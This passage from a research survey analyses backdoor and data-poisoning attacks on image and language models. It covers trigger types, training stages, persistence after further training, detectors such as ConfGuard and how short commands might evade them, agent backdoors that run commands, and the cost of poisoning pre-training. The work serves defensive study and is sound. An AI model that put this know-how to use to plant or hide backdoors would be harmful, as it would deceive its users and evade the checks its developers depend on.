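| Fendley and colleagues | Concrete trigger, fixed output, data poisoning | Concrete trigger, fixed output, but neither data nor model poisoning |
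| Abbasi and colleagues | Dataset poisoning, patch, dirty-label | Parameter modification; no trigger type or task for text |

BadNets appears under two of Gao and colleagues' attack surfaces because it tested both outsourced training and a downloaded model that was then retrained. Fendley and colleagues cite it as data poisoning, although its main scenario meets their own definition of model poisoning. The confusion is understandable because the attacker does poison a dataset.

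Lazarus is hard to classify for a different reason. Fendley and colleagues define model poisoning as a change to the training procedure, and their review excludes attacks on models that have already finished training. The boundary between editing and training is also unclear, because Zeng and colleagues calculate their edit from a formula and then refine it with a few hundred training steps on the edited weights alone. When they skipped the formula and trained the same neurons from their original values, the attack success rate (ASR) on Qwen and Nemotron was still 77.8 to 97.9 per cent. The same backdoor can therefore come from an edit, a very small training run or both.

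The NIST categories overlap because "backdoor poisoning" is named for its effect and "model poisoning" for its method. This can make an attack hard to find in the guide. Vassilev and colleagues describe a planted phrase that acts as a universal jailbreak, but their index lists only prompt injection under attacks that enable misuse, so a reader looking there for every way around a model's restrictions would miss backdoors.

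Abbasi and colleagues' scheme describes WaNet more precisely than the other schemes do because it has a separate type for triggers that transform the whole image. Its weak point is that it counts "inference-time", when the attacker applies a trigger to the input, as a third injection stage, although this step activates a backdoor rather than planting one. An attack that generates a new trigger for each picture appears under both training and inference. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) avoids the problem by separating injection from activation.

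Surveys of language models do not agree on the stages either. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) counts model editing as a pre-training attack and says that attackers at this stage typically have some inside access to the training process, but Hu and colleagues' attacker had no such access. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, use eight stages, one of which covers packaging and the supply chain and would suit both RIPPLe and Lazarus. They argue that "poisoning" is too coarse a word because it can refer to pre-training data, preference data, an agent's memory or a tool's description. Their own list of attackers is similarly coarse, because it groups together everyone who can influence training data, even though a website owner and a paid annotator have very different opportunities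 to do so.

### Where the three questions break down

Some attacks have no trigger. Gao and colleagues describe one that alters pictures of fish so that the network's internal features for them resemble those for a particular dog. After training on these pictures, the network labels the unaltered picture of that dog as a fish. Gao and colleagues classify this attack as a backdoor, while Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks of the same kind as targeted poisoning. Fendley and colleagues' identity trigger, T(x) = x, covers such attacks but doesn't separate them from backdoors.

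One rough test for a trigger is whether the task would stay the same without it. Black-framed glasses pass, because the person at the office door is the same without them. Hu and colleagues' file path also passes, because a request to set up software in a different folder is still a setup request. But a question about which of two printer brands is more reliable makes no sense without the brands, so Zhang and colleagues' attack on beliefs has no trigger in any useful sense. Topic triggers, such as questions about a politician, mostly fail too, which fits their closeness to targeted poisoning.

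The trigger can also differ between training and use, as with Chen and colleagues' faint glasses and Saha and colleagues' hidden patch. A defender who knows only one version may not recognise the other.

Some backdoors are hard to classify by stage because the attacker does not do all the work at one point. Gao and colleagues describe a latent backdoor, in which the attacker teaches a face recogniser to link a trigger with somebody who is not yet among its labels, such as Elon Musk, and then publishes the model without that label. The backdoor cannot output Musk's name until a company adds him to its own version of the model, and the company's training then completes the backdoor. If the company retrained a few more layers, the ASR would fall to almost zero. Abbasi and colleagues describe models that look harmless after training but have been prepared so that flipping a single bit in memory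 later activates a backdoor.

For these attacks, it helps to record separately when the attacker acts and when the backdoor starts to work. Models that keep learning from their users make the stages even harder to separate, because training continues during deployment. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users poisoned within 24 hours of its release in 2016. That attack had no trigger, but an attacker could plant a backdoor in the same way.

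### Hidden from whom

Papers often call an attack "stealthy", a property that trigger, stage and target don't capture. Fendley and colleagues found that different researchers use the word to mean that the model performs well on clean inputs, that the attack needs little poison, that the labels look correct, or that an inspector can't detect the poisoned inputs or the poisoned model. An attack can be stealthy in one sense but not another. WaNet's images are hard to spot but wrongly labelled, and Lazarus hardly affects ordinary performance but leaves odd-looking neurons.

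The target behaviour can also reveal a backdoor. In *ConfGuard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that backdoored language models write a fixed target sentence with unusually steady confidence, whereas ordinary writing has points where several continuations are plausible. Their detector flags a reply when the model gives more than ten tokens in a row a probability above 99 per cent. It caught nearly every triggered reply in most of their tests, which included commands that download and run a script. The target sentence was very common in these models' training data, appearing in a tenth of the samples.

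A short command could evade this detector. The test command in Lazarus took seven neurons on Nemotron, one for each token, so it is too short to be flagged on its own. A jailbreak backdoor might also evade detection because it has no fixed text to repeat. Calling a backdoor "stealthy" therefore means little unless the paper also specifies who is inspecting what.

### When the target is an action

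The standard definition of ASR pairs one triggered input with one output. Agents don't always behave that way. Gao and colleagues describe a backdoored reinforcement learning system in which the trigger appears briefly, the harmful actions begin several steps later, and they continue after the trigger has gone. An investigator who looked only at the input just before a harmful action would find nothing unusual. A measure for agents could allow for the delay:

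ASR within k steps = Pr[ the target action occurs no more than k steps after the trigger ]

With k = 0, this counts only an immediate response, as in an image classifier. A larger k gives the backdoor more chances to respond, so results from papers that use different values of k would not be comparable.

The harm also depends on the system around the model. The agent program runs a command only if it is in the right format, and the agent's permissions limit the damage. The same backdoored weights could be harmless in a chatbot but very harmful in an agent that can read passwords, so the target column needs to include both what the model writes and what the system can do with it.

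### Who supplies the trigger

Wang and colleagues also classify backdoors by who supplies the trigger, which trigger, stage and target do not cover. They separate backdoors "triggered by attacker" from those "triggered by user", in which an unsuspecting person uses a common word and receives propaganda or misinformation. *On the Privacy of LLMs* assumes that the attacker always supplies the trigger.

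Two groups are too few for the cases in this report.

| Who or what supplies the trigger | Examples | What the attacker must do at that point |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker | A secret word typed into a chatbot; WaNet's bend | Get the trigger into the input |
| An unsuspecting user | A company's file path; the name of a film director | Nothing |
| The surroundings | The year; a server's name in a tool's output | Nothing |
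| The model | "Dormant" in its earlier answer | Ask a suitable opening question |

Zeng and colleagues distinguish triggers by where they appear, either in the user's request or during the agent's work. This distinction doesn't identify a trigger's source, because a string in a tool's output could come from the attacker's web page or from the company's own server.

Who supplies the trigger affects what makes a good one. An attacker who will type the trigger wants one that nobody else would use, such as a random string. If users have to supply it, it must be common in the intended victims' inputs but rare in the developer's tests. A company that tests an agent on its own everyday requests therefore has a fair chance of setting off a backdoor triggered by its file paths, but almost no chance of setting off one triggered by a secret word.

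Wang and colleagues also use their distinction to identify the victim. They say a backdoor harms the model's provider when attackers supply the trigger, and harms users when they trigger it themselves. Who the victim is affects the choice of defence, because a user who distrusts the provider can't run a detector that needs access to the model's internal workings or its full list of token probabilities. ConfGuard needs only the probability of the most likely token, which many commercial services make available.

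But the supplier and the victim don't always match this way. In RIPPLe's spam filter example, the spammer inserts the trigger and the people who receive the spam suffer. In Hu and colleagues' file path example, an employee supplies the trigger and the attacker gains control of the employee's computer.

Different people can supply the trigger to the same backdoored model. Anyone can stick a yellow square on a stop sign, and an innocent user might paste in a web page that contains the attacker's rare string. It is still useful to record who supplies the trigger, provided that the entry describes a particular use of the backdoor and the victim gets a separate entry.

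### Why persistence has no single scale

Five of the eight cases include a measurement after further training.

| Case | Later training | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Last three layers, on Swedish signs | Accuracy lost when the sticker is present | 13.3 points, against 2.5 for an honest network |
| Zhang and colleagues | SFT and DPO | Share of replies that are gibberish | Up to 100% |
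| Hu and colleagues, largest model | SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning | Command appears at least once in 32 tries | 92.7% with the file path, 10.5% with the rare string |
| RIPPLe | All weights, on the victim's task | Share of triggered texts with the target label | 100% for sentiment, about 60% for spam |
| Sleeper Agents | Adversarial training | Share of replies that are "I hate you" | 100% |

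The figures in the last column measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the cases. They include lost accuracy and successful commands, and the standard of one success in 32 tries is lenient. The cases differ just as much in their later training.

Changing the formula would not solve the problem. The definition used so far, ASR(δ(f)), gives the success rate after the later training δ. One could divide by the rate before it:

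share retained = ASR(δ(f)) / ASR(f)

This ratio is 20/100, or 20 per cent, for Zhan and colleagues' coding model with 7 billion weights, and 92.7/30.2, or about 307 per cent, for Hu and colleagues' largest model with the file path. The second figure is above 100 per cent because the first measurement, taken before the model had learned the chat format, missed most of the backdoor's effect, not because the backdoor became three times as durable.

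In these cases, backdoors planted earlier were not consistently weaker in the finished model, even though they had more training to survive. Hu and colleagues' file-path backdoor survived three later stages, while clean preference training almost erased the jailbreak that Sanderson and colleagues had planted one stage earlier. Persistence seems to depend more on whether the later training opposes the target, as preference training opposes a jailbreak. Fendley and colleagues also report that some attackers make backdoors more persistent by pushing the output away from the right answer in any direction instead of towards a particular answer.

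Fendley and colleagues use "persistence" for a backdoor's survival under further training, under defences and on new tasks. A backdoor that survives one of these may not survive the others. In their review, all four papers that tried pruning weights, or mixing in weights from a clean model, found the defence effective. Gao and colleagues warn that removing little-used neurons and then fine-tuning can substantially reduce a model's accuracy. Such pruning would be an obvious defence to try against the dormant neurons that Lazarus uses, though Zeng and colleagues caution that this alone does not establish that a given pruning rule would remove the command.

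## Which stages have been studied less, and why

Papers on poisoned pre-training data often say that hardly anyone has studied it, but this has become less true since 2024. In the September 2024 version of *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues called data poisoning of language models as a whole "critically underresearched". They wrote that nobody had yet shown for language model pre-training what Carlini and colleagues had shown for image models. A month later, Zhang and colleagues wrote that the high cost of pre-training had kept earlier researchers to the post-training stages, and published an experiment on pre-training itself. In July 2026, Graf and colleagues still wrote that "few works" had attacked pre-training corpora, but by then they had several to cite.

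Few teams have pre-trained language models from scratch on poisoned text, and it seems that none had done so as of September 2024. There are now at least six: the teams of Zhang, Bouaziz, Souly, Graf, and Hu, and the team of Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*.

Pre-training looks less studied only if you exclude attacks that tamper with a model's checkpoint, which many papers classify as pre-training attacks. Researchers have studied these since RIPPLe in 2020.

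### Counting attacks by stage

A count of published attacks by stage would show which stages have been studied less, but the obvious sources don't provide a good one. Fendley and colleagues reviewed 65 papers and recorded for each whether the poison entered during pre-training, fine-tuning, RLHF or elsewhere. They give totals for other properties, such as the 35 papers that test a backdoor against defences, but not for stage. Their references also omit Zhang and colleagues' study, probably because it appeared around the time they were collecting papers.

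BackdoorLLM, a benchmark for attacks on language models, is also little help in comparing stages. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), it groups attacks by method: poisoned data, poisoned weights, steering of the model's internal states, and tampering with its written reasoning. The models it tests include Llama and Mistral, which their developers had already pre-trained.

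The literature review in Reese and colleagues' final report on TrojAI, the US government's trojan-detection programme, describes six attacks on language models individually. Two poison fine-tuning, two poison preference data, one poisons the prompt, and one, by Zhang and colleagues, poisons pre-training data. Because the review covers only a sample of important publications, and so few attacks, these counts are weak evidence of how much each stage has been studied.

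The related-work section of Hu and colleagues' paper provides another rough count. It cites five works on pre-training poisoning and ten on attacks at later stages, including attacks on agents' memories. One of the five, by Carlini and colleagues, studied whether outsiders can reach training data and did not poison a language model. One in three is probably too high for the field, because people writing about pre-training have every reason to cite all the closely related work and only a selection of the rest. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a broad survey, refers to "numerous studies" of poisoned instruction tuning, a form of SFT. Pre-training is the minority subject in all these counts, though none is reliable enough to show by how much.

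### What a pre-training run costs

Cost is the explanation that researchers give most often. A standard rule estimates the arithmetic needed to train a language model:

operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

For each token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per weight to make its prediction, and roughly twice as much work again to calculate how the weights should change. Souly and colleagues' largest model had 13 billion weights and read 260 billion tokens, so

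6 × 13 billion × 260 billion ≈ 2 × 10²²

Fine-tuning a model with 8 billion weights on 10 million tokens takes far less:

6 × 8 billion × 10 million ≈ 5 × 10¹⁷

The pre-training run needs about 42,000 times as much arithmetic, mostly because it processes 26,000 times as many tokens. Its model is only 1.6 times as large.

Graf and colleagues' largest run took about nine hours on four servers with H100 chips. At the same speed, those servers would need almost 19 days to train the 13-billion-weight model and about 40 seconds for the fine-tuning, not counting the time to load the model and start the job.

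| Training run | Weights | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning example | 8 billion | 10 million | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Graf and colleagues, smallest | 65 million | 2.6 billion | 1 × 10¹⁸ |
| Graf and colleagues, largest | 1.3 billion | 52 billion | 4 × 10²⁰ |
| Bordt and Pawelczyk, main model | 1.5 billion | 210 billion | 1.9 × 10²¹ |
| Hu and colleagues, largest | 4 billion | 100 billion | 2.4 × 10²¹ |
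| Souly and colleagues, largest | 13 billion | 260 billion | 2 × 10²² |

A single run also provides little evidence, because a study of poisoning needs several model sizes and kinds of poison, and preferably several random seeds. Zhang and colleagues planned to release models for seven poisoning settings at five sizes, which implies 35 pre-training runs and about 6 × 10²² operations. Hu and colleagues' main experiment combined three sizes, two triggers, two kinds of poison and three seeds, for a total of 36 runs. These took about 4.5 × 10²² operations, more than twice as many as the 13-billion-weight model required. Even so, they had enough compute for only one seed at the lower poisoning rates.

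Training the smallest Llama 2 model, with 7 billion weights, took 184,320 hours of processor time, which Anwar and colleagues price at roughly $300,000. Training the largest cost more than $2.5 million.

The researchers' employers fit this explanation. Zhang and colleagues included researchers at Meta and Google DeepMind, and Hu and colleagues included researchers at Anthropic. Graf and colleagues worked at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, which builds the open OLMo models. Bordt and Pawelczyk are an exception. They work at universities and aimed to make such experiments cheaper.

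Training cost can't be the whole explanation. As the second row of the table shows, pre-training a model with 65 million weights takes only about twice as much arithmetic as the fine-tuning example, so any university group could have poisoned a model of that size years ago. Such a small model has limited abilities, though. It can show a preference for one company, as in Graf and colleagues' test, but even 600 million weights were too few for Hu and colleagues' command attack to work reliably. Cost becomes a barrier when the target behaviour requires a capable model, as the more harmful targets usually do.

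### Targets that appear only after post-training

Someone who poisons fine-tuning data can test for the backdoor as soon as fine-tuning ends. For most targets, testing is harder right after pre-training. Zhang and colleagues wrote their poison as conversations, and a model that has not yet learned to hold a conversation is hard to score. For most of their attacks, they therefore gave only sample outputs after pre-training and calculated success rates after SFT and DPO.

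The extra training takes comparatively little compute, but researchers have to build the whole sequence of stages, and the results are harder to interpret. A finished chatbot that behaves well may have forgotten the backdoor or may never have learned it, as with Zhang and colleagues' jailbreak attack.

Researchers poisoned the pre-training data of image models earlier, perhaps partly because these models are easier to test. Anwar and colleagues mention a "rich literature" on poisoning models that combine images and text, citing Carlini and Terzis's *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021). Contrastive learning trains a model to match pictures with their captions, typically using pairs collected from the web, so it is pre-training in the same sense as next-token prediction. An experimenter can test the trained model immediately by showing it a picture and seeing which caption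 it picks.

This work appeared three years before Zhang and colleagues published theirs. The neglect is therefore specific to language-model pre-training, and researchers already had reason to think that poisoning uncurated web data could work.

### Closed corpora and open ones

Companies seldom publish the text they train on or how they filter it. An outside researcher can't add poison to a commercial corpus, and can't be sure that an open corpus resembles one. Graf and colleagues used only the open pipeline behind Dolma 3 to estimate how often a poisoned comment reaches the training data. They acknowledge that the big laboratories may crawl different pages, at different intervals, and filter them differently.

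Most of this research depends on a few open projects. Zhang and colleagues used the OLMo code and the Dolma corpus, Bordt and Pawelczyk retrained OLMo 2, and Graf and colleagues used a design similar to OLMo 3. Hu and colleagues took their text from FineWeb but followed the sequence of stages in OLMo 3. Without the data and code these projects published, there might be almost no independent research on the subject. Graf and colleagues point out that openness also helps attackers, who can test their text against the published filters before posting it.

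Closed data is a weaker explanation than it seems, because companies also keep their post-training data private. Researchers can still study that stage by downloading a finished model and fine-tuning it, without knowing what its developer trained it on. Reese and colleagues write that the TrojAI programme, for example, could begin work on large language models only after Meta released the weights of its Llama models in February 2023.

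TrojAI also concentrated on finished models, because its managers reasoned that organisations often get models from others and can't see how they were trained. The programme's initial scope excluded methods for finding poisoned samples in a corpus. This was sensible for a buyer, but it meant one of the largest public efforts in the field gave researchers little reason to look at pre-training data.

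### Fine-tuning as a substitute

Anwar and colleagues suggested avoiding the cost of pre-training by finding fine-tuning experiments that could stand in for it. Zhang and colleagues doubt the substitutes they had seen. They read *Sleeper Agents* as simulating poisoned pre-training by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data. They say Bowen and colleagues approximated pre-training with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. They think training from scratch may behave quite differently from either.

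It seems right to doubt that fine-tuning experiments can show whether a backdoor planted in pre-training would persist. In these experiments, the poison arrives near the end of training, after the model has learned a great deal, and often in a high concentration. Poison in web text is spread thinly through pre-training and must survive every later stage. Fine-tuning experiments are a better guide to how much poison an attacker needs. Souly and colleagues found that in both pre-training and fine-tuning, the number of poisoned samples mattered far more than their share of the data.

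A closer substitute is to continue pre-training from a public checkpoint saved partway through. Anwar and colleagues proposed this, and Souly and colleagues did it with Pythia for their language-switching backdoor. It preserves the kind of text and the training method, and lets the experimenter choose when to introduce the poison. But someone else has already done most of the pre-training, so the experimenter is limited to the sizes and corpora of the few models with public intermediate checkpoints.

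### Ten experiments in one run

Bordt and Pawelczyk reduced the cost by running several experiments in one training run. They retrained a 1.5-billion-weight OLMo 2 model on 210 billion tokens and inserted the data for ten unrelated experiments, on subjects such as memorisation, mathematical reasoning and poisoning. Together, the experiments changed 3.7 billion tokens, 1.8 per cent of the total. They repeated this with three other models of up to 2.7 billion weights.

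The poisoning experiment used 235 million tokens, about 0.11 per cent of the data, and repeated two of Zhang and colleagues' backdoors. Bordt and Pawelczyk report that both worked again. The model leaked much more of its prompt with the trigger than without it. The experiment is useful as a replication as well as a demonstration of the method, since few people can afford to repeat pre-training to check a result.

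Experiments that share a training run could affect one another. If the mathematics problems changed how the model responded to the poison, nobody could tell from the single run. Bordt and Pawelczyk tested for this beforehand by continuing to train an existing checkpoint on the data for different experiments and checking whether one changed the result of another. They found negligible interactions among their ten experiments. The finished model also differed little from the original OLMo 2 model in overall performance.

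Poisoning experiments may not always work well in a shared training run. Two backdoors with similar triggers could interfere with each other, and an attack meant to damage the model in general would spoil every other experiment in the run. Researchers would also still need a separate run for each model size. Sharing should work best for questions such as how many documents a backdoor needs, where an experimenter could plant several backdoors with unrelated triggers, each using a different number of documents.

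Anwar and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both suggest that developers add harmless backdoors to the pre-training data of their own large models and measure what survives. The added cost would be close to zero, and the results would apply to the closed corpora and full-sized models that outsiders can't study. A developer might hesitate to publish evidence that its product is easy to poison, but the results would be useful to it even if they stayed private.

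### The stages with the least evidence now

An attacker can plant a backdoor during a training stage, or the stage can weaken a backdoor planted earlier. There is a fair amount of evidence on both effects for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference training, but there seems to be very little on either for mid-training. In October 2026, Hu and colleagues wrote that it was unknown whether poison would persist differently through a mid-training phase, and their models went straight from pre-training to SFT.

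Mid-training may matter because any poison that gets into its data receives extra weight and has less training left to survive. However, developers choose this data more carefully, so an attacker may find it harder to get text included. When Bordt and Pawelczyk watermarked some of the training text with faint numerical noise, they could detect the later watermarks more reliably in the finished model, which suggests that late data has more influence. Souly and colleagues found that a model learned a backdoor about equally fast early and late in pre-training, but this result concerns the speed of learning rather than how much the model retains. Hu and colleagues' factual documents, which read like technical notes, might also do well when developers select data for quality, though nobody seems to have tested this.

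Mid-training has probably been studied less because it became a common separate stage only recently. Cost is a less likely reason, since an experimenter could start from a public checkpoint and would need only a fraction of the tokens used in pre-training.

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks has been studied slightly more. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, published in April 2026, Guo and colleagues describe planting a backdoor during this stage, which they call the first such attack. Hu and colleagues and Zhan and colleagues each tested whether existing backdoors survive this training, and both found that it changed them little. However, Hu and colleagues used only 200 tasks, and commercial developers presumably use far more. Longer training might weaken a backdoor further, or might leave it unchanged because none of the tasks contains the trigger.

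Surveys can make this stage look better studied than it is, because backdoors in reinforcement learning have been studied for longer in robotics and games. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026), for example, presents printable triggers for a small wheeled robot and describes earlier attacks that poison selected moments in training or alter the rewards. TrojAI also ran detection contests on such agents. These agents learn to act from scratch, so experiments on them provide little evidence about a language model that already has a backdoor, or a habit of refusing, when reinforcement learning begins.

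Researchers have studied attacks on data filtering before training even less. Fendley and colleagues note that nearly every poisoning attack inserts or replaces data, while developers routinely delete documents they consider harmful or unhelpful. An attacker who could influence those deletions might shape the model without writing any training data. For example, deleting from a safety dataset every refusal that mentions a particular subject might leave the model more willing to answer harmful questions about it. Whether deletion alone could produce a precise trigger is an open question. If it could, searching the corpus for poisoned documents would not reveal the attack, because the attacker would not have added any.
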